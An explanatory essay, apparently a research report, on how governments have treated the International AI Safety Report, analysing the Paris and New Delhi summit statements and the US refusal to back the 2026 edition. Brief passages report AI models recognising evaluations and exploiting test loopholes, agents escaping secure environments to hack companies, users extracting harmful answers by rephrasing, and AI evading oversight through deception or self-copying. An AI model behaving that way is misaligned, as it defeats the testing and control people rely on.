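# How Governments Have Received the International AI Safety Report Since the 2025 Paris Summit

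## What the Report is and what counts as a government's response to it

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform many different tasks. Written by experts, the Report reviews published research on what such systems can do, what risks they bring and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it. The Report originated at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the governments present agreed to support it.

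The first full edition of the Report came out on 29 January 2025, just after a new administration took office in Washington. Within two weeks, governments met again at the AI Action Summit in Paris; the Bletchley meeting had been called the AI Safety Summit. Officials began to talk more about innovation and growth, but the Report kept appearing. How governments have treated it since then is some evidence of whether scientific agreement about a risk still influences policy after politicians lose interest in the subject. Interpreting that evidence depends on how much agreement the Report contains and what a government commits itself to by supporting it, and both are less than the Report's reputation suggests.

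### Who commissioned it, who writes it and who pays

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the second day of the Bletchley summit, records that the countries represented there agreed to support the development of an independent report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of the time. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The UK government's summary of the summit states more mildly that all countries attending "welcomed" the initiative. In January 2025, a UK press release titled *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* described the Report as "mandated" by more than 30 countries, including France, China and the United States. These descriptions all refer to the same event, and the earlier ones are more exact. Governments endorsed the making of a report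 but did not promise to cite it or act on it.

An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, with 75 contributing experts. The full edition of January 2025 had 96 and covered evidence available up to 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3, which led Bengio (2025) to add a note to *International AI Safety Report* warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. Because an annual report was too slow, the project introduced the Key Update, a short interim report between full editions. Mila, the Montreal AI institute that helps to run the project, justifies these updates by noting that significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks. The first came out on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks; another followed on 25 November.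 The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, ahead of the summit in New Delhi. It drops the 2025 edition's chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Most of the traceable funding for the Report comes from the UK. Find Tender's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a procurement notice from August 2024, puts the UK's contract with Mila for the first report at £200,000. For the 2026 edition, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025) says that the government needed an outside organisation to recruit, employ and pay the writers. A separate notice, Find Tender's *International Resource*, records a direct award of £720,000 to Mila for roughly ten months from June 2025. The secretariat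 sits in the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK body that tests frontier AI, with a smaller team at Mila. The UK government's web page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, says that the UK will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The 2026 edition still lists nine AISI staff.

The same officials overstate the Report's independence when they write that there was "no industry or government influence over the content"; "no control" would be a safer description. Bengio has the final say on the text, and he writes that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence. But the secretariat collates comments, coordinates edits and advises him on how to make the text suitable for a policy audience, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 draft.

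### What a government does when it backs the Report

A government backs the Report by nominating someone to its Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the panel's rules for the interim report and the first full edition. Each nation present at Bletchley could name a representative. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they cannot find one, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Governments do not approve the text, vote on it or sign it. The UK's press release presents the Report as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but that body's member governments do approve its summaries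 for policymakers.

Panel members made little use of the right to object in the interim report. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes a page of differing views, all from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. Seoighe thought the tone was too negative and might lead policymakers to conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on fundamental rights and on AI's effects on education and democracy. The Chinese and American nominees recorded no objections. Their silence is weak evidence of assent, since it shows only that they did not disagree strongly enough to record an objection.

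The nominees may also speak only for themselves. In the 2025 edition, the United States and New Zealand sent people from government departments, while Japan sent a Sony executive and Germany sent the head of a research centre. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the panel list as of July 2025, says that the panel "will share and promote the findings" in members' own countries. This is the closest thing to a duty at home, and it applies to the panel rather than to ministries.

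A disclaimer in the 2025 edition states that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor, or "any of the governments that have supported its development". The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent". Bengio and colleagues add that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the Report "does not make specific policy recommendations". A minister can therefore consistently support the Report while rejecting many of its findings and declining to regulate.

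Some ministers go further and write a foreword to the Report. In January 2025 the British and French ministers, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, wrote of mastering the risks of AI and said there would be no adoption without safety. A year later the British foreword, by Kanishka Narayan, discussed trust, adoption, opportunity and growth. It did not use the word "risk", although the Report is about risks and Narayan's department had paid for it. In the same edition India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writing as host of the next summit, did call safety and security critical priorities.

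Thirty countries nominated panel members for the 2025 edition, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies. The 2026 list is the same except that it omits the United States, which commented on drafts of that edition. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a commentary on the episode, quotes Bengio as saying that the United States then "declined to sign the final version". The published rules contain no signing step, so by declining, the American government withheld its public association with the document.

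### What the editions agree on, and where agreement stops

Both full editions report that capabilities are growing quickly and unevenly. The 2025 edition compares current models with those from a few years earlier, which could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. By the 2026 edition, leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still failed at tasks such as counting objects in a picture. These results date from late 2025, and models have improved well beyond them since.

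The evidence of misuse grew stronger between the two editions. The 2025 edition already described scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material made with AI as established harms. It reported that state-sponsored actors were "exploring" AI to survey targets for cyberattacks, and a year later the next edition reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using it in their operations. The 2025 edition also mentions one company that had raised its assessment of the biological weapons risk from its best model from low to medium. During 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices build such weapons.

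Both editions find that safeguards are improving but insufficient. The 2025 edition concludes that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. The 2026 edition reports that harmful answers have become harder to extract from a model, but users sometimes still manage it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and nearly all of this was voluntary. However, testing a model before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

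Experts disagree about loss of control, which the 2026 edition defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The 2024 interim report found no expert consensus on how likely the worst risks were, including loss of control, or when they might arrive. The 2025 edition reports that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The 2026 edition reports the same range of opinion, from people who find human extinction plausible to those who think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, whether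 they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Economists are similarly split over AI's effect on jobs, and nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity.

Experts broadly agreed that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but that reassuring finding is now dated. The 2026 edition describes the relevant behaviours as rudimentary and mostly confined to laboratory settings. In August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on AI to discuss what it called incidents of loss of control. An escape that the developer can still end does not meet the Report's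 definition of loss of control, but it is much more serious than behaviour confined to a laboratory.

This limits what a government can fairly be accused of ignoring. The 2025 edition says that a scientific consensus on the risks of advanced AI "is still being forged", and that in many cases it therefore puts forward no confident view. A government that never mentions loss of control has left out a serious possibility on which experts disagree, but it has not contradicted settled science. The editions do agree, on solid evidence, that criminals are using AI and that a clean test result does not prove a model safe, so a government that writes about AI and security as though either were untrue has a much weaker excuse.

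### The evidence dilemma

Both editions of the Report describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which arises because AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly. The Report gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of the tools becoming available. The 2025 edition points to arrangements that may ease the dilemma, including triggering specific precautions when new evidence of a risk appears and requiring developers to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. The 2026 edition slightly strengthens the case against acting early by adding that early interventions might be harmful or become entrenched.

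The Report does not say which error is worse. This matters for anyone counting citations, because governments that regulate and governments that decline to can each quote a different half of the dilemma and still represent the Report correctly. Others have presented the idea less evenly. In July 2026 the UN Panel, a 40-member scientific body created by the General Assembly, issued a press release about its first findings. As Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relays it, governing AI well depends on scientific evidence, which may become clear only after the chance to use it has passed. That sentence omits the risk of acting too soon.

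### Five kinds of response and what each can prove

Governments, and the bodies they create, have responded to the Report in five ways.

| Response | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the process | Nominating a panel member, paying, hosting or writing a foreword | The UK pays Mila to employ the writers |
| Named citation | An official text refers to the Report by name | Australia's industry department summarises the 2026 edition on its website |
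| Overlap without attribution | An official text makes the same points or uses the same categories without naming the Report | The UN Panel's press release restates half of the evidence dilemma |
| Omission | An official text on AI leaves the Report out where a reader would expect it | The closing statement of the Paris summit does not mention it |
| Refusal | A government openly declines to back the Report | The United States declines to sign the 2026 edition |

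Support for the process is easy to document. It shows that a government wanted to take part, or at least did not mind taking part. In the UK's case it also shows a greater commitment, because the UK provides money and staff. But it is weak evidence that a government agrees with the Report's findings.

A named citation proves that someone in a government knew of the Report and was willing to be seen using it. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu, lists the Australian organisations that contributed and sets out findings. DSIT did much the same for the 2025 edition in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs a select committee of the House of Commons. Neither text shows that the Report changed a decision, and DSIT had paid for the Report. Showing influence requires further evidence, such as an earlier draft of a law that lacked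 the relevant provision, or an official's explanation of where the provision came from.

Overlap is the hardest to interpret, because two texts can resemble each other when one borrowed from the other or when both drew on an older source. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which predates the Report, had already singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as risks of frontier AI, so a policy document that lists those risks may not have drawn on the Report. Sometimes the same people worked on both texts. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, for example, which is enough to explain why an argument in its press release resembles one in the Report. Overlap is persuasive evidence of influence when the shared wording is distinctive to the Report and the dates fit, but it is still circumstantial.

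Anyone can check whether a document omits the Report by searching the text, but an omission is informative only where there was reason to expect a mention. Bengio's team prepared the 2025 edition for the Paris summit and presented it there, and the host of the New Delhi summit wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. The Report's absence from those summits' closing statements is therefore informative in a way that its absence from a national strategy on data centres would not be. Without drafts or testimony, readers usually cannot tell why a summit statement omits the Report. Many delegations work on the text, and a missing reference may reflect the host's priorities, one delegation's objection, a wish for brevity or lack of interest.

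Refusal is the least ambiguous of the five acts, provided that someone confirms it. An empty seat alone does not establish refusal, since Australia and the Philippines were both "awaiting nomination" on the July 2025 panel list and both were back among the nominating countries in the 2026 edition. The American absence counts as a refusal because Bengio said publicly that the United States had declined. Even a confirmed refusal does not reveal the government's reason, which may be an objection to the findings, to the word "safety", or to joint international projects in general.

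## The Paris and New Delhi summits: two closing statements that leave the Report out

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union closed the AI Seoul Summit with the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They noted the interim report, resolved to advance further "evidence-based reports on AI risk" and expected the final version before the next summit, in France. Bengio's team delivered it twelve days before that summit began. Yet the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025 does not mention the Report, and neither does the declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi a year later, about two weeks after the 2026 edition came out.

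### How French officials spoke of the Report

France changed the subject of the summit before Donald Trump was elected in November 2024. In July of that year, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that France had "deprioritized" the misuse and loss of control of frontier AI in favour of its own vision of AI governance. Trump's election may have strengthened that preference.

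Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, nevertheless praised the Report when it appeared. In the UK government's press release of 29 January 2025, she said that the work of Bengio and the international team "must be perpetuated in the long term" and called safety a crucial foundation for trust and adoption. According to the same release, the Report's insights would inform "crucial discussions" at the summit less than two weeks later.

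The organisers of that summit were cooler towards the Report. The French presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* credits Bletchley with starting an effort to establish "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence". This almost certainly refers to the Report, which the press kit does not name. In the next sentence the organisers move on to say that the time had come for technical solutions and common standards. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, wrote in her introduction that she wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality".

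Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, reports that Bouverot had also dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". In an interview shortly before the summit, she claimed more narrowly that there is no evidence today of AI escaping human control. The 2025 edition supports this claim about the systems of the time. Experts disagreed about the following years, but that was no reason to drop the subject. Bouverot did not deny that AI carries risks in general. The French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* quotes her as saying that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks".

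Two much-repeated details of the Paris summit come from *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet published by RUSI, a defence and security institute in London. They describe banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They also write that the summit played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI, but they don't attribute that phrase to anyone, so it is poor evidence of what any French official said. The banners are more telling because the host wanted to advertise science over speculation, yet gave no prominent place to the new review of the science it had available.

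### Where Bengio presented it

The press kit describes a week of events that began on 6 February with two days of scientific talks at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, followed by a weekend on culture. The summit proper opened on 10 February in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall, with a day of talks and round tables "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence". Heads of state and government met there on 11 February, while companies and investors had a "Business Day" at Station F, a campus for start-ups. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) brought 50 projects on "AI for good" to the Grand Palais. Officials also used the day to present the results of 35 "AI Convergence" challenges, which had started only in November, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2025).

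The mood at the Paris summit matched its programme. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told delegates that the biggest risk could be missing out, and that Macron offered French nuclear power to data centres with the words "Plug, baby, plug". The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. OpenAI executives said that government leaders were more interested in private, too, in getting large data centres built at home. Some speakers did give warnings, mainly trade union leaders worried about jobs.

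Bengio spent the summit at its side events. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, counts around a hundred of them and calls him "omnipresent" there. One was a conference on AI testing on 11 February, organised by the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique. Its programme, *AI evaluation and learning from high-stakes industries and technologies*, gives Bengio ten minutes from 5.45 p.m. to present the Report. According to a later paper by the organisers, Renaissance Numérique (2025), the conference was held at a law firm, with Microsoft and the association Impact AI as partners.

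Critics give harsher accounts, which agree that the Report was off the main stage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, writes that the organisers relegated discussion of the Report to "a back room", and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* uses the same words. Neither identifies the room, and they may be describing the same occasion or repeating the same talk. Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, writes that the Report was "pushed" into one of many side events. No French source contradicts these accounts.

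Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and says that discussions of risk were "excised" from the summit, which is too strong. The University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, a participant's account, mentions a panel in the Grand Palais on trust, AI governance and industry commitments, and "Trusted AI" was one of the summit's five official themes. The organisers did drop the review they had promised in the press kit of the voluntary safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, which included writing frameworks for managing severe risks. CSIS reports that many of the companies had kept their word, but that none presented its framework at the event. Several presented theirs in Paris hotels instead, at sessions that Ó hÉigeartaigh says participating organisations arranged in a hurry. A public review would have somewhat embarrassed the hosts, since Wildeford notes that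 Mistral, France's leading AI company, had promised a framework in Seoul and not produced one, but there is no evidence that this is why the organisers dropped it.

One explanation sympathetic to the organisers comes from a summary of the summit in the online library of AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency. Its author found the Report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules", and repeats a joke by a former Chinese ambassador to London, who summed the Report up as "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read). The complaint about length is fair, as the 2025 edition runs to 298 pages, but the Report does not recommend any rules, so that complaint is unfair. The author also acknowledges that the Report discusses open-weight models at length, a subject the French organisers cared about a good deal.

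Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity".

### The Paris statement

The Paris summit's closing statement is officially titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has six paragraphs and lists 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. (CSIS counts 61.) China signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

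In the first paragraph, the signatories ground their work in "science, solutions" and "policy standards". The safety chapter of the French press kit is organised around the same three categories and gives the scientific consensus begun at Bletchley as its example of science. The signatories mention science but leave out that example. In the statement's second paragraph, they commit to AI that is, among many other things, safe, secure and trustworthy, and to helping developing countries build their own capacity.

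The third paragraph, the longest, is where the Report would most naturally have appeared. The signatories acknowledge existing multilateral work on AI and name nine sources of it: UN resolutions, the UN's Global Digital Compact, a UNESCO recommendation, the African Union's strategy, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20. A list that includes "the works of" the OECD could also have included a scientific assessment that France and other signatories had backed, even though the Report is neither a body nor an agreement.

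The rest of that paragraph sets out six priorities, such as narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI sustainable. It then announces a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. This makes the omission stranger, because the 2025 edition has a chapter on the environment and reviews the evidence on employment. France could have cited it in support of its own agenda without mentioning human extinction.

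In the fourth paragraph, on governance, the signatories list safety as one of about ten questions for global reflection and reaffirm their commitment to start the UN Panel, which did not yet exist. They endorse the idea of an international scientific body on AI but do not mention the Report, which had already been published.

The fifth paragraph is the first devoted to safety. In it, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. The next sentence is the only one in the document to use the word "risks": "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The statement does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The press kit had gone further, promising that the summit's deliverables would deal with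 cybersecurity and with "serious risks" from malicious use. The sixth paragraph lists upcoming meetings, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but does not mention another edition of the Report.

A note attached to the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025) limits it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This limit does not explain why the signatories left out weapons, because the ministers in Seoul had followed the same approach and still warned about non-state groups using AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

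### Who took the Report out, if anyone did

Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January 2025, one day after the Report came out, and printed it in full. The draft matches the final statement almost word for word and does not mention the Report. Another copy, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), went to member states on 7 February. It differs from both in one sentence of the fourth paragraph, in which the signatories work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" rather than take note of discussions in international forums. Transformer later called the draft and the final statement identical, which is correct apart from minor differences in wording.

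Either the Report was never in the text or someone removed it before 30 January, so it was not cut in the last days of negotiation. Lack of time is not a good explanation for the omission, because France had signed the Seoul ministers' statement and had known for eight months that the Report was coming.

American pressure may also explain why the Report was left out, though the evidence is indirect. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a story in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The final text repeatedly mentions the environment and the United Nations, so if the United States did make these demands, France ignored two of them. Carnegie's article suggests that France needed little persuading to leave out existential risk. As Ó hÉigeartaigh retells it, the story does not mention the Report.

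### What the Bletchley and Seoul texts did

A fair comparison has to allow for how rarely summit texts mention the Report. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, predates the Report and so does not name it. But the signatories put "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI risks first on their agenda, which closely matches the Report's purpose. They expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

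Leaders of ten countries and the European Union opened the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 with a short text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It mentions risks only in general terms and does not mention the interim report, which had just come out. Ministers named the Report in their statement the next day, which is the only one of the five main texts from four summits to do so.

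By that count, such omissions are normal. But the ministers had made two commitments that concerned Paris. They had said they looked forward to the Report, and they had agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier AI system would become severe, aiming to have proposals ready before the French summit. They suggested that a system might cross such a threshold if it could give meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission. Of the 27 countries behind that text, 21 later signed the Paris statement, which mentions neither the Report nor the thresholds.

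This supports Transformer's most serious charge, that the Paris statement builds on none of the earlier commitments. The newsletter's later claim that the summit "ignored them entirely" overlooks the fifth paragraph. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, says the text "builds on the work" of Bletchley and Seoul. This is generous, because the signatories praise the two summits but add nothing to their work on risk. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* gives the most accurate account, complaining that there were no substantial commitments to AI safety even though the Report was finished.

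The phrase "AI safety" appears in paragraph five, although CSIS suggests that it "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are missing from the list, as Wildeford points out, but there is no evidence that they refused, and the first three endorsed the next summit's declaration.

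### The New Delhi Declaration

India had more reason than France to mention the Report. Its minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had written a foreword to the 2026 edition. The publishers' announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said on 3 February that the findings would inform discussions at India's AI Impact Summit later that month. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by attendees, reports that Bengio presented the findings in New Delhi and describes an event for 300,000 people that was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". At the summit, Vaishnaw called for collective efforts to mitigate AI risks and said that human safety must remain central, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

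The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the final text with a list of 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The text covers seven themes, which the organisers called chakras, ranging from access to AI resources to energy efficiency. Under most of them, the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" a product of the summit, such as a charter, a playbook or a set of principles, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text.

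One theme, "Secure and Trusted AI", corresponds to the subject of the Report and consists of two short paragraphs. In the first, the endorsers call secure, trustworthy and robust AI foundational to trust and to economic and social benefits. They recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". In the second, they recognise the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, along with its accompanying guidance note. The text does not specify what AI systems need to be secured against.

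Some of the New Delhi declaration's wording suggests how much the summit series had changed since Bletchley. At Bletchley, governments said that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent. The New Delhi declaration says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Whether or not the revision was deliberate, it replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and lowers the urgency. The international working group that prepared this theme was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the declaration's heading replaces "Safe" with "Secure".

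That change was in place by 10 February, a week after the Report's 2026 edition came out, when the EU's member states received a draft of the declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final declaration repeats the draft's section on secure AI word for word and elsewhere corrects only small language errors. The cover note calls the draft "revised", so an earlier version existed, and only comparing the two could show whether negotiators had removed a reference to safety or to the Report. As in Paris, the later drafting shows no sign of a dispute over the Report.

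New Delhi's omission of the Report is also less pointed than Paris's. The Paris statement lists nine outside sources of work on AI but not the Report. The New Delhi statement refers only to "existing international and other initiatives" and names none of them, not even the earlier summits or the UN's resolutions. Every document it does name came out of the summit itself. This suggests that the drafters wanted to promote the summit's own products and keep the text easy to endorse, but it is harder to infer their opinion of the Report.

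The table compares the five texts. For Paris, it includes only what the signatories call a risk, not their broader worries about jobs, energy or market concentration.

| Closing text | Does it name the Report? | Risks it names |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No; the host commissioned the Report in a separate statement | Misuse, problems of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation |
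| Seoul leaders' declaration, 21 May 2024 | No | Risks in general |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 22 May 2024 | Yes, the interim report | Chemical and biological weapons, AI evading human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Harm to information integrity |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | No | None |

Companies also made promises in New Delhi, called frontier AI commitments. The fullest description comes from Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview for the think tank Carnegie India, describes voluntary promises to consider the needs of the Global South and to track and publish data on who uses AI and for what. Two companies declined to sign, which Ravindran says sidetracked the process. In the similarly named Frontier AI Safety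 Commitments, made in Seoul, companies had instead promised to explain how they would manage severe risks from their own models.

Ravindran defends this as a safety measure because he counts job losses as a safety issue, and he argues that nobody can make sensible policy on them without knowing where AI is in use. This is reasonable as labour policy, since usage data from the companies would help economists measure AI's effect on employment. But the data would do little to show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

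### The hosts' case

France and India both argued that the earlier summits had been too narrow. Bletchley brought together 28 countries and the European Union, while Paris brought together more than a hundred countries. According to the French press kit, only seven countries take part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 take part in none. For the governments of those 119 countries, the immediate danger may well be going without AI, or depending entirely on a few foreign companies for it. Some critics of the Paris statement still saw value in it. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward", although he wanted much stronger efforts against systemic risks.

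Others welcomed the end of the old framing. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* argues that "AI safety" had always been a malleable term, which policymakers adopted because fears of extinction embarrassed them but they did not dare to dismiss those fears altogether. This has some truth as a description of political language, but it applies poorly to the Report, most of which concerns matters such as fraud, cyberattacks and the reliability of tests.

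The wider agenda can explain why safety took up less room in Paris and New Delhi, but it cannot by itself explain why the closing statements no longer mentioned the Report, which would have taken half a sentence. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which mentions the Report, warns of biological weapons and has a section on inclusion and developing countries. A statement can evidently cover all of this and still attract governments from the Global South. By February 2025, the hosts' priorities had changed, and so had what the United States was willing to sign.

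India's defence is more developed than France's, and Ravindran makes it best. He rejects the view that his country abandoned safety. His group, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan, produced the Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note, which sets out the issues a national AI policy should address. Twenty-two countries endorsed the note. The group deliberately avoided prescriptions because, he says, almost none of those countries would have supported the note otherwise. He also thinks opening a summit in the Global South with existential risk would have been a mistake when AI could improve basic health care and public services for so many people. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian think tank MP-IDSA, similarly emphasises inclusion and results that are workable at home.

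Parts of this are correct. The summit did produce the Commons and the note, and the declaration mentions both. Tests suited to Indian languages or to places with little data are lacking, and developing them is safety work by any sensible definition. Brookings researchers, who are not advocates for India's government, also conclude that safety persists as a practical problem of testing and standards. But when Ravindran spoke in June 2026, the Commons had no adequate budget for development work and could only collect what others had made.

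Ravindran's numbers are less convincing. According to Carnegie India's summary of the interview, more than 60% of the summit's events focused on safety, trust and cross-border collaboration. In the transcript, his list is "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That could cover most of a conference on AI and development, so the figure is weak evidence of how much time went to the risks in the Report. He also imagines someone starting the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". He may have meant this only as a caricature, but nothing in the Report supports that estimate or any other.

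Some critics of the Paris summit did not want India to restore the old agenda. In early 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that trying to combine extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would be "a mistake" because it would produce weak results on all of them, and that work on frontier AI should continue in smaller, more technical channels. Campos and Touzet preferred to split future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and the other for its public benefits. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that the Report's absence from the New Delhi Declaration is no great loss, provided that governments take the Report seriously somewhere else.

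Ravindran, one of the people behind India's position, chose the Report when Singh asked him to name one paper or report on AI safety that everybody should read. He recommended the 2025 edition in particular, and said he disagreed with many things in the new one.

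## The US federal government: from named supporter to refusal

The United States helped to commission the Report, had an official on the panel for the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, then declined to back it. There is no record of another government doing the same. The refusal matters more than most because many of the leading models the Report discusses come from American companies. Yet the US government later acted against some of the risks the Report describes, in one case by cutting foreigners off from two of the world's most capable models.

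### Support from an outgoing administration

The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce as the American panel member. The writing was finished while Joe Biden was still president, and the report came out nine days after Donald Trump took office. Khan's listing therefore reflects a decision by the Biden administration. The Trump administration had little time to withdraw his name, so its silence in those nine days is not evidence of its view of the report.

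Commerce was the natural department to send someone because it houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the Biden administration had set up a US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company.

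American concern about severe AI risks predates the Report. Days before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about models that could seriously threaten security. Its examples of such threats were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These closely match the gravest risks in the Report, so an official who worried about them in 2025 did not necessarily get that concern from the Report. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

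### From Paris to the AI Action Plan

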